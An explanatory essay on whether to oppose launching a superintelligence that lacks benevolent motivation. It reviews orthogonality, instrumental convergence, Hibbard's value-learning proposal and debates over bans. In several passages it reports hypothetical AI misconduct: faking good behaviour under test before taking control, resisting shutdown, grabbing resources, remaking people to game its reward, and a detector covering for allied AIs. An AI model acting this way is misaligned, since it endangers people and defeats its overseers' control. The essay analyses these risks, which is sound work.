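# Arguments for and against opposing the launch of a superintelligence that lacks benevolent motivation

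## The claim, its four premises and the terms it uses

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they intend to build one. Some writers hold that nobody should launch a superintelligence that does not care about people, because its dangers outweigh its benefits. Their opponents disagree for different reasons. Some expect that a superintelligence would be kind, or at least useful, even if nobody designed it to be. Others object that people will die while the world waits for the medicine it might bring. Many doubt that anyone could enforce a refusal or a ban, and fear that trying would only let someone less careful get ahead.

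### Terms

Definitions of superintelligence differ slightly in how capable a system must be. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets a higher bar, requiring a system to substantially surpass humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has used two definitions in a single campaign. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, requires a system to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while the press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, requires this only on "most" tasks. The difference hardly matters for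 a philosophical argument, but it would matter for a law, since a ban with the "most tasks" threshold would take effect a good deal earlier than one covering only systems that outperform everyone at nearly all tasks.

Benevolent motivation means wanting people's well-being for their own sake. Some authors, including the computer scientist Bill Hibbard and Michael Prinzing, call it love. Prinzing's *Friendly superintelligent AI* supports this usage with a psychological study by Hegi and Bergner. Their subjects consistently found it very contradictory to say that two people loved each other when the description of the relationship left out "investment in the well-being of the other, for his or her own sake". Hegi and Bergner found no other feature that was necessary in this way.

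Under this definition, a benevolent system need not be obedient. Prinzing gives the example of Abe, who loves Bea but won't get her the house by the sea she wants because he thinks it would be bad for her. Good behaviour also doesn't prove benevolence. MIRI compares today's training methods to teaching a tiger not to eat its keeper. The tiger learns that certain acts bring certain results, but it doesn't come to share the keeper's wish to live. Finally, the definition doesn't require feelings. By an AI's "goal", MIRI's researchers mean a particular outcome that the AI persistently changes the world to bring about, and "wanting" here means only having a goal in that sense.

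A loveless superintelligence is one without benevolent motivation, whether it is hostile to people or merely indifferent. Most of the literature is concerned with indifference. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, found that serious authors almost uniformly dismiss the robot uprising as a film plot, since malice is a human trait and there is no reason to expect it to arise in a machine by itself. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of MIRI gives an example of harm without malice. An AI that needs energy for a project unrelated to people encloses the sun to collect its output, and the Earth's biosphere freezes.

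A loveless superintelligence might care nothing for people and still obey its operators, or it might have no long-range goals that people could obstruct. "Loveless" therefore doesn't mean dangerous by definition, and the argument would be empty if it did. How realistic these possibilities are is discussed under the second premise below, but they show that the philosophical claim differs from the public one. The Future of Life Institute's signatories want scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", and a reliably obedient machine could meet that condition without any love for people.

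Launch means putting a system into operation where it can act on the world, including inside the company that built it. Internal use counts because a company may use a new system for AI research long before customers get access to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI systems doing such research could produce substantially superhuman ones within months or a few years.

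The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a narrower notion of launch, closer to rollout at scale. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) separates the time until a system becomes technically deployable from any further delay that people choose before deploying it. He notes in a footnote that there may be no specific moment of launch, only a continuous run of advances, deployments and integration into the economy. He keeps the single moment as a simplification and expects his reasoning to carry over to messier cases. That seems right for weighing drawbacks against benefits. A gradual process is a bigger problem for anyone who proposes to refuse a launch, because each step may look too small to count as one.

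### The four premises

The claim that nobody should launch a loveless superintelligence rests on four premises:

1. Benevolence does not come with intelligence.
2. A loveless superintelligence would probably be disastrous.
3. The expected harm exceeds the benefits forgone.
4. Refusing to launch is feasible and leaves the world safer than the alternatives.

MIRI makes its own case in much the same order. Most of the objections address one premise at a time, so a person can accept everything the argument claims about the superintelligence and still reject the policy of opposing its launch.

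Premise 1 draws on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) presents the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* as a claim about which minds are possible, so it does not show that developers will build an uncaring one. MIRI supports that prediction with an argument about training. Developers reward a neural network's behaviour rather than writing goals into it, so the network may end up pursuing something that merely accompanied the rewarded behaviour during training. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected for the spread of genes and produced humans with a taste for sugar and fat that served them well until they invented junk food.

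Anyone who expects a sufficiently intelligent being to see what is right and act on it, or to care about people at least a tiny bit, enough to leave them alone, is denying premise 1. Soares replies to the second expectation that making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as the entire problem of giving it the right goals, though he does not argue this in depth. Prinzing's plan to instruct an AI to love humanity is not an objection to premise 1, because it assumes that someone has to make the AI benevolent.

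Premise 2 depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, because those means help with almost any goal. Bostrom's 2012 examples include staying in existence and keeping one's present goals, while MIRI stresses gaining resources and control. People then become obstacles, both because they use air, water and sunlight and because they are the only beings around who might build a rival superintelligence.

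One objection is that such a system would find people useful, since the law of comparative advantage shows that even a party who is better at everything can gain from trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that the law breaks down when the stronger party has more to gain from overpowering the weaker one than from voluntary trade. Its example is the horse, which people did not keep employing once they had cars. Soares adds that the remaining horses are there because some humans like having them around, so the outcome again depends on benevolence.

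In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, makes a better objection to premise 2. He grants that alien motives are a problem in a system that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can, but argues that developers need not build such systems. His objection is strong for AIs of intermediate capability, where he himself finds it most reassuring, and weaker for superintelligence. MIRI's researchers would dispute it at any high level of capability, because they think solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, and companies want machines that can solve such problems.

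Bostrom's 2026 paper makes the main objection to premise 3. Bostrom writes that some 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that a superintelligence that went well might prevent most of these deaths. He therefore compares a launch to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that rushing ahead destroys the benefits people hope to gain.

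Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, because "probably disastrous" leaves some chance of a good outcome. Bostrom argues that, for people alive today, even a high probability of catastrophe can be worth accepting. He deliberately leaves future generations out of that calculation. Two people who agree on the odds can therefore disagree about premise 3 because they disagree about whose interests count.

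Premise 4 joins two claims that are in tension. A single developer can refuse to launch at any time, but this does little for the world's safety if the others carry on. MIRI concedes that a cautious project that halts does nothing to stop an incautious one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An agreement that covered every country would do far more but is far harder to get. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist.

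Critics also doubt that a ban, once in force, would make the world safer. Eden thinks it would push research underground, into private labs whose experiments nobody monitors. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, work might move to less scrupulous actors, the means of enforcement might make a totalitarian future more likely, and chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead dangerously when it ends. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, shares some of these worries in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He is most concerned that international restraint would concentrate power, and that careless versions would cede ground to authoritarian regimes.

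### Two positions that sound alike

The claim that nobody should launch a superintelligence that does not care about us can be understood in two ways. The narrow position opposes launching a particular system that people know or suspect does not care about us. The broad position opposes launching any superintelligence for now, on the ground that nobody can tell whether it would care about us.

How far the narrow and broad positions differ depends largely on whether anyone can test for benevolence. MIRI thinks nobody can, because a system that lacked benevolence but could plan at all would behave well under test and wait for a real chance to take control. MIRI also has little hope of identifying a system's motives from the inner workings of its network. It therefore takes the broad position and wants no superintelligence built, at minimum until there is a scientific consensus that people can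 build one without destroying themselves. If MIRI is right about testing, every superintelligence would be suspect, and anyone who takes the word "suspect" seriously would have to oppose them all, even on the narrow position. If there were a good test, the two positions would differ again, because the narrow one would allow the launch of a system that passed.

They also differ over what may happen before a launch. Someone with the narrow position can let a company train a superintelligence, study it and then decide whether to launch it. Bostrom's 2026 advice is often roughly similar: to reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment. The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for a prohibition on development itself, which would leave no finished system to study. One of its two conditions for lifting the prohibition, "strong public buy-in", is unrelated to the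 machine's motives, so even a superintelligence that every expert believed to be benevolent would remain prohibited until it had public support.

The claim does not require opposing superintelligence forever. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a global ban, write that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds.

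### Refusal, moratorium and relinquishment

Whichever position a person holds, they still have to say who should stop, for how long, and what exactly they should stop doing.

| | Whom it binds | For how long | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to launch | One developer or state | As long as that developer or state chooses | Release and internal use of a system; training and research can go on |
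| Moratorium | Several developers or states, by agreement or law | Until stated conditions hold | Depends on the terms: release, large training runs, some research |
| Relinquishment | Everyone who gives up the technology, ideally the whole world | For good, with no plan to resume | The whole line of work, research included |

Carlsmith draws a similar line between individual and collective restraint, and describes two ways for a developer to act alone. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead", which means slowing down to work on safety, but only until its rivals catch up. A developer can also drop out of the race and fall behind, perhaps because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will. The remaining developers are then as dangerous as before, although the one that left can still provide safety research to everyone. Carlsmith's kinds of restraint include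 slower development, so they can start earlier than a refusal to launch, which can begin with a finished system.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is a moratorium that would cover all countries and last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. It would stop large training runs, along with research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring, but people could keep using current AI. Scher and colleagues accept that this means giving up beneficial capabilities. Safety research is an awkward point for any moratorium because some of it needs capable AI systems to work on. Carlsmith observes that the most extreme version, an indefinite shutdown of nearly all AI development, can fail to leave room for the alignment research that is the main reason to buy time.

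Eden traces relinquishment, the suggestion that governments outlaw research that may lead to superintelligence, to the computer scientist Bill Joy, writing in 2000. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute do not go so far, since both name conditions for resuming. In practice, a moratorium can still be hard to distinguish from relinquishment. Bostrom points out that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to favour building superintelligence after some very long delay. One of the fourteen dangers Bostrom lists is that a pause its supporters presented as brief becomes a permanent ban, or that governments extend it indefinitely without ever deciding to make it permanent.

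## Hibbard's case for machines that love people, and against a ban

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, accepts the narrow position that nobody should launch a superintelligence that does not care about people, and he agrees with most of the argument for it. But he opposes a ban on intelligent machines, and so rejects the broad position that nobody should launch any superintelligence for now. He does not expect benevolence to come with intelligence. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for *Computer Graphics*, he proposes that regulations require designers to build benevolence in.

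### Values instead of laws

Hibbard starts from the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov made up in 1942. In order of priority, they require a robot not to harm people, to obey them, and to protect itself. Hibbard objects that laws are always ambiguous, so somebody has to judge how they apply. A superintelligent machine judging its own case would be like a lawyer looking for loopholes. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, he adds that human judges would do no better, because the cases would be too complex for them.

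Hibbard's alternative comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out behaviours and repeats those that bring a reward. He thinks human and animal minds also learn this way, with rewards such as food and the avoidance of pain. He calls these basic rewards values, or emotions. A machine would work out its own behaviour, but its designers could choose what rewards it. If they made it want people "to be happy and prosper", it would have the emotion Hibbard calls love.

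Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, which makes it hard to learn which actions were good. Hibbard's solution is a simulation model, with which the machine predicts the consequences of what it might do. It then adds up the predicted rewards, giving less weight to later ones. In the standard notation of reinforcement learning, the value of an action *a* is

V(a) = Σ γᵗ · E[sₜ | a]

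where sₜ is people's satisfaction *t* years from now, E[sₜ | a] is the level the machine expects if it does *a*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, satisfaction ten years from now counts for about a thousandth of satisfaction today. If γ is 0.99, it counts for about nine-tenths.

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), Hibbard asks for discount rates that heavily favour long-term life satisfaction, so that the machine does not pander to immediate pleasure and leave people unhappy later. He also prefers people's own expressions of satisfaction to any formula for well-being, because he thinks this best respects their freedom.

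### Whose happiness, and how much

Combining the satisfaction of many people is harder. Hibbard warned from the beginning against maximising average happiness, since this could reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. If three people have satisfaction levels of 8, 8 and 2, and the third dies, the average rises from 6 to 8. In 2001 his model was a mother who values each of her children and concentrates on the one who needs her most. By 2005 he had borrowed a more exact rule from the philosopher John Rawls, under which the machine tries to maximise the happiness of the least happy people.

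Taken alone, Rawls's rule has the same flaw as the average, because the same death raises the lowest level from 2 to 8. Hibbard suggests that the machine keep counting people after they die, at the lowest possible value. This removes the incentive to kill, but once anyone has died, the minimum stays at the bottom of the scale and nothing the machine does for the living can raise it. Hibbard does not mention this problem, though he does see that a living person whom nothing could cheer up would cause it too, and he hopes that a superintelligence could help everyone. A better fix would be to compare the next-worst-off people whenever the worst-off are equally badly off in every option.

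Hibbard also wants the machine to have no values in its own interest, not even a desire for human company, since some people want to be left alone. It may develop interests of its own indirectly, for example in better simulations, because these help it serve people. Hibbard considers such derived interests safe because they remain subordinate to human ones. In 2005 he added that the machine should acquire more computing resources only when it predicts a net gain in human happiness. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about instrumental convergence, but it works only if the machine has the right idea of human happiness.

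### The smiling dolls

Hibbard's 2001 plan for giving it that idea had two stages. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objected to this on a mailing list in May 2003. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes his objection that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the machine as well as happy people would. The fault would stay hidden until the machine was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins. In a later version of the objection, the machine fills the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

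Hibbard answered in 2005 that the objection assumes people can recognise human beings and their happiness better than a superintelligence can, which he called absurd. He added that the machine should keep relearning what counts as a person and as happiness, much as people keep relearning to read the faces of those they care about. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of a contradiction, arguing that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face.

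Yudkowsky replies in *Magical Categories* that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would wish. Suppose the training examples are photographs of human smiles, marked positive, and of frowns, cats and boats, marked negative. Both "smiling human" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit all the examples. The machine can tell a molecular smiley face from a person, but the examples don't determine whether the difference matters. The number of possible concepts is enormous. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Yudkowsky also argues that even a perfect concept of a human smile would not make the plan safe, because a powerful enough machine could wire people's faces into a permanent grin.

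Hibbard's reply therefore addresses only a machine that mistakes dolls for people, not one that can tell them apart but has no reason to care. The 2001 design is especially vulnerable because the simple machines fix the values before the intelligent one exists, and its later intelligence does not improve them. Constant relearning is an improvement, but it needs some standard of what is correct. If that standard depends on how people express themselves, the machine can change it by changing the people.

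Hibbard eventually found this flaw himself. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he writes that his machine would modify people so that it could satisfy them more easily. He regards this as the true error in his idea, still rejects the alleged error about smiley faces, and calls that dispute moot. The two failures are more alike than he allows, because in both the machine finds an easier way to get its reward than improving people's lives. The problem also extends beyond happiness. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI at or above the human level in a wide range of domains), Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a machine told to satisfy people's preferences might rewrite their brains to give them easier ones.

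### Prinzing's equal love

Prinzing tries to avoid such outcomes by making love itself the goal, rather than any outward sign of it. He would start with a roughly human-level AI that its makers expect to improve itself into a superintelligence, and instruct it to love humanity. Its understanding of love would deepen as it became more intelligent.

Prinzing wants machines to have two of the kinds of love that psychologists distinguish. Companionate love is the trusting, honest and respectful love between close friends and relatives, and a person can feel it for many people at once. Compassionate love is selfless and responds to distress or need. He leaves out romantic love and attachment to a particular individual. He also thinks love brings constraints that an instruction to promote well-being would lack. For example, someone who kills a healthy man and uses his organs to save five others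 cannot plausibly claim to have loved him. The same constraints would presumably stop a machine from remaking people to suit itself, so Prinzing has at least the outline of an answer to the flaw Hibbard found.

The love must be equal, or the machine might help one person to harm another. If Abe wants to see Bea destitute, a machine that loves them both has a reason to refuse him. Prinzing suspects that if each of them demanded that it take sides, the machine would withdraw from both and hope for a reconciliation. If people merely want incompatible things, it could separate them, giving a hedge fund manager and a hermit each a part of the planet to live in as they like. Hibbard's rule would sacrifice a great deal of happiness among the better-off for a tiny gain to the worst-off, which loving everyone equally does not obviously require.

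Prinzing openly assumes that the AI has already learned the concept of love and that someone has turned it into computer code. He argues only that love should be easier to learn than what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, the goal Yudkowsky once proposed. A machine could study many loving relationships, but there are no examples of these idealised wishes. This is an advantage, but in Yudkowsky's argument about smiles, the machine goes wrong by learning from examples. A machine could also learn exactly what love is without loving anyone. Prinzing's proposal describes a good goal but doesn't explain how to give a machine that goal or how to check that it has it.

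### Joy's call for relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

When Hibbard began writing, the most prominent alternative to his plan was to give up the technology. In the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. His warning carried unusual weight because he had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems. He worried that the products of these technologies could copy themselves and so get out of human control, and he wanted society to relinquish all three technologies.

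Joy dated his unease to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who published a reply six months after Joy's article appeared. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agrees that the dangers are real and says he helped bring them to Joy's attention, but he disagrees about how much technology to give up. Nanotechnology, he argues, results from a trend towards smaller parts across all of technology, and many projects with different aims contribute to it. Abandoning such a broad field would deprive cancer patients of treatments and drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it.

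Kurzweil instead favours what he calls fine-grained relinquishment. For example, he cites a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not develop machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also wants regulators, surveillance and technical defences. He is somewhat reassured by the example of computer viruses, because he estimates that their damage is well under 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He expects people to respond far more vigorously to a threat that could kill on a large scale than to viruses of this kind.

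The comparison with computer viruses is weak because networks survived the many attacks that led to better defences, while people might not survive even one attack by a hostile or indifferent superintelligence. The argument about driving work underground is stronger, but it depends on how small a secret project can be. Kurzweil's own example of a danger is a pathogen that any college biotechnology laboratory could make. His principle also allows people to oppose the launch of a loveless superintelligence, since they would be giving up one dangerous product and keeping the rest of computing.

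### Are the benefits too tempting, and the projects too easy to hide?

Hibbard shares Kurzweil's doubts about a ban and in 2005 gave three reasons of his own:

- Intelligent machines will bring such large practical benefits that people will find them hard to resist.
- As technology advances, organisations will find it ever easier to build them without a government noticing.
- Regulated superintelligent machines would be good at detecting illegal ones.

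Hibbard concludes that the safest course is to develop superintelligence under regulation rather than wait to be surprised by an outlaw project. He would support legal projects with public research money to help them outcompete illegal ones, and extend the regulation worldwide through treaties.

The main benefit Hibbard has in mind is wealth without work, which he thinks voters in democracies will never agree to forgo. He expects them to accept a requirement that machines love people, as they accepted safety rules for cars and household chemicals, because such requirements make products serve them better. He may be right about public opinion, but he offers little evidence for this prediction. His argument also counts mostly against permanent relinquishment. Voters who hope for wealth without work could still support a moratorium if they believed that a launch now would destroy both them and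 the wealth. Hibbard himself supports an early ban on intelligent weapons and cites the ban on biological weapons as a reasonably successful precedent, so he does not think every useful technology is irresistible.

Hibbard's argument that projects will become easier to hide also weakens his own plan, because an illegal project that can escape a ban can also escape a law about machine values. In the same essay, he hopes that superintelligence will arrive slowly, because a machine would need long interaction with the human world to learn about it, which would be "time consuming and hard to conceal". These two claims conflict unless he means that concealment is hard now and will become easy later. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that several authors think AGI would be much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons, but they reply that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments,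 which others might detect. That reply looks stronger now that frontier AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the need for chips to argue that a ban need not be very invasive.

Hibbard calls for regulation as a middle way between a ban and no restrictions, but it has most of the difficulties of a ban. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that he gives little detail. They argue that regulation would have to cover the whole world, since a single uncooperative country might cause a catastrophe, and that it might prove ineffective if developers privately thought the danger exaggerated. There is also no clear line between AGI and narrower systems, so it is hard to say whom the rules would cover. They still support regulation in general, because many technologies have come under international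 control and they consider an arms race one of the worst possibilities. They also survey relinquishment, but do not list it among the most promising proposals.

Hibbard later raised a difficulty with regulating AI in *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an interview with Luke Muehlhauser. He compares an American banking law of 1933, which was 37 pages long, with one of 2010, which was 848. He expects large numbers of lawyers, helped by the AI systems being regulated, to make AI regulation just as complicated. A law requiring machines to love people would suffer badly from this, because somebody would have to define love and prove in court that a machine lacked it. A limit on what anyone may build would be simpler to write, whatever its other faults.

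### Building the benevolent machine first

Hibbard claims that regulated superintelligences could detect illegal ones. This is an argument for building a benevolent machine first, as protection against the others. It would be a strong argument if such a machine were available, but it assumes that somebody can build one before anyone builds a machine that doesn't love people, and that people can tell which kind they have.

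In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), a debate with Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), Hibbard concedes that he has no proof of a solution to the technical problem and says that AI "before the technical and political problems are solved will be a disaster". He is still fairly hopeful, arguing that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Because nearly everyone regards human extinction as about the worst thing that could happen, he argues, even a rough model of those values should rule it out.

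Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation". He compared getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and act on them to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. He also listed futures that people would hate even though humanity survives, such as one in which machines keep everyone lying on the ground in drugged bliss. Hibbard's argument about extinction does not cover these futures or explain how the machine would come to be motivated by the values it had learned.

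Muehlhauser and Hibbard also disagreed about whether to try to slow AI development. Muehlhauser wanted to speed up safety research and slow down work on capabilities, so that safe superhuman AI would come before the arbitrary kind. He suggested persuading a few leading researchers to hold back, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat had when he left the Manhattan Project. Hibbard thought that slowing down was impossible because businesses, armies and medical researchers had so much to gain from AI, and that the effort would be better spent on safety. But if nobody can slow the field and nobody has a solution, there is no particular reason to expect the benevolent machine to come first. Building it first seems to require some restraint, at least from developers who would otherwise build something worse sooner.

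Recognising benevolence may be harder still. Sotala and Yampolskiy share MIRI's worry that a system with the wrong goals could fake good behaviour. They also conclude that plans to integrate AGIs into society and police the dangerous ones need trustworthy AGIs to do the policing. Hibbard's detectors would need to be trustworthy too, since a loveless superintelligence in that role could overlook its allies or report only its rivals.

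Hibbard's own design shows how licensing could fail without any deceit. If a government had adopted his proposal in 2001 and licensed a machine that met it in full, inspectors would have found a system that valued human happiness, had no selfish aims and followed its published specification. By Hibbard's account in 2012, the machine would then have altered people to make them easier to please. He took eleven years to acknowledge the error, although critics had been attacking the proposal since at least 2003.

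In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard proposes publishing the design as one safeguard, arguing that many people could then search it for errors. This might well have exposed the flaw in his early proposal sooner. But publication would help less with values that a machine learns, since these do not appear in the published code, and it would give outlaws a design they could alter to remove the machine's love for people.

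Part of the argument still holds if the machines used for detection are much less powerful. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe two suggestions by the researcher Carl Shulman. Narrow AI systems or early AGIs could analyse surveillance data for signs of forbidden projects, and machines could serve as treaty inspectors, with access to everything but permission to report only violations. Such systems would have to be reliable, but a narrow one would not need to love people. They would also make a moratorium easier to enforce, so their existence would not be an argument against one.

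Even a perfectly obedient superintelligent detector would raise a further problem. In 2012 Hibbard said that he worried less about AI exterminating everyone than about AI that serves a few rich and powerful people and dominates the rest. In 2015 he added that a world with a single powerful AI system would carry its own risks. A machine that could find every hidden project on Earth and stay ahead of whatever they produced would come close to being that system.

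## Fox and Shulman's argument that intelligence does not bring benevolence

Muehlhauser told Hibbard in 2012 that a machine could learn human values without coming to care about them. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) had already examined three ways greater intelligence might make a machine kinder. Cooperation might benefit the machine, the machine might acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that each is either insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately bring it about.

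### Three routes from intelligence to kindness

People often cooperate because they expect something in return, want a good reputation, or live in a society that punishes misbehaviour. According to LessWrong's *Benevolence* (2012), a wiki entry that Fox edited, such reasons apply to a machine only while people are roughly its equals in power. A selfish agent cooperates only as long as

C > T − pL

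where C is what it gains by cooperating, T is what it could gain by taking what it wants, p is the chance that others can punish it, and L is what the punishment would cost. As a machine becomes more powerful, T rises and p falls towards zero. C falls too, once the machine can do people's work better than they can.

Thompson (2025), an economist at the University of Mississippi, thinks that a superintelligence could still benefit from cooperating with people. He models one that wants only to acquire things and finds that it stops short of taking everything under surprisingly weak conditions. If several superintelligences compete, people can flee from one that treats them badly. If there is only one, it has a stake in everything people produce, so it has a reason not to ruin them, like a ruler who lives off taxes.

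This is a serious argument for expecting restraint from a selfish machine, but the lone ruler's restraint lasts only while people are worth keeping. Suppose people produce Y a year, the machine takes a share t of that, and it could get M a year by using the same land and energy itself. Keeping people benefits the machine only while tY > M. Since t can't exceed 1, no tax rate makes people worth keeping once M is larger than Y. MIRI's example of the horse fits this pattern.

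Partnerships between animals raise the same problem. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of gelada monkeys, which let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. Very unequal species, such as people and bees, also form such partnerships. But people get honey and pollination from bees, and treat insects that give them nothing quite differently.

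Fox also used the example of horses in a talk, to show how little kindness people extend to animals that can't reward or punish them. Lincoln Cannon, in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), objects that the animal rights movement is gaining influence, though he agrees with Fox that nobody should rely on benevolence emerging by itself. His objection shows that kindness doesn't always require a reward. However, people who campaign for animals already have some sympathy for them, and a machine might not.

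A lasting kind disposition would be safer than cooperation for profit, because it could survive a shift in power. Bostrom describes how a selfish agent might acquire something like it. If others won't make deals with an agent they can't trust, the agent has a reason to make keeping its promises a final goal and to let them verify the change. This works only if the agent needs its partners' business and they can read its goals. People can't yet read a machine's goals reliably, and a superintelligence might not need their business. While a machine still depends on people, pretending to change may also be easier than changing.

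The last possibility is that a machine comes to value human welfare for its own sake. People sometimes go through this kind of moral shift, which the LessWrong entry connects with the philosopher Immanuel Kant. According to the entry, this is unlikely in a very powerful machine, because changing goals usually makes an agent less likely to achieve its current ones.

Fox and Shulman's general model of intelligence leaves no room for such a shift. The model is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives simpler explanations more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. In simplified form, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

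Σ P(e) · R(a, e)

where P(e) is the probability of explanation *e* and R(a, e) is the reward for *a* if *e* is true. Greater intelligence means better probabilities and a better search for actions, but R stays the same. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that such a system cannot revise its own reward function. (The co-author here is Michael Cannon, not Lincoln.) AIXI shows clearly how intelligence and kindness can come apart, but a real machine may not work like AIXI.

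### The two theses and what follows from them

Bostrom made the more general case in 2012. His orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and final goals as independent, so an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. He allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold complex goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

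The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental values would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal can lead to unlimited acquisition. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to check that it had made 32, as long as it had no better use for them.

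Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* makes the common objection that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than intelligence. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies. But Bostrom's argument doesn't require an urge to dominate. He notes that people have no drive to fill out tax returns, yet they do it to avoid trouble.

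Together the two theses lead to premise 2, that a loveless superintelligence would probably be disastrous:

1. A superintelligence can have a final goal that gives no weight to human welfare.
2. For almost any such goal, more resources and fewer threats would help.
3. A superintelligence would notice this and could act on it.
4. People are a possible threat, and their bodies, land and energy are resources.
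5. Such a machine therefore harms people whenever this serves its goal better than leaving them alone or cooperating.

Designers might create conditions in which the machine does best by helping people. Bostrom warns that if those conditions changed, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

The conclusion holds only if the machine pursues its goal over a long period and is powerful enough to get its way. Bostrom also concedes that other powerful agents would complicate the machine's reasons in ways that nobody fully understands.

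The larger gap concerns how often developers would produce such a machine. If L stands for "the system is loveless" and D for "disaster follows", then the risk of disaster from a loveless system in a given launch is

P(L) × P(D | L)

Instrumental convergence is a reason to think P(D | L) is high. The orthogonality thesis is only about what is logically possible, so Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when a launch is worth the risk needs a probability that his 2012 paper does not give.

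The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), calls "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group, including humanity, is automatically nice. He is right that this isn't reason enough by itself, but people restrain each other partly because none of them is overwhelmingly powerful, and a superintelligence might be. Bostrom's one claim about likelihood is that a machine that values only the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. This matters less if developers train systems instead of writing goals into them. Nobody has much reason to want the first kind of machine, either.

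### Would it see what is right and act on it?

Some philosophers expect intelligence to bring good motives. The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) examines several versions of this view. One comes from Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may have a common root. If so, removing a system's moral sensitivity would damage its general intelligence. A loveless superintelligence would still be possible but unlikely, so Railton's suggestion bears directly on P(L).

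Dung replies that understanding morality is different from wanting to follow it. A superintelligence might write the best papers on ethics and still want only paperclips. It would also have little reason to give up that goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. In a newsletter summary of the paper with the same title, Dung compares the superintelligence to a footballer who wants the team to win. A player who lost this goal might join the other side, which would hurt the team's chances.

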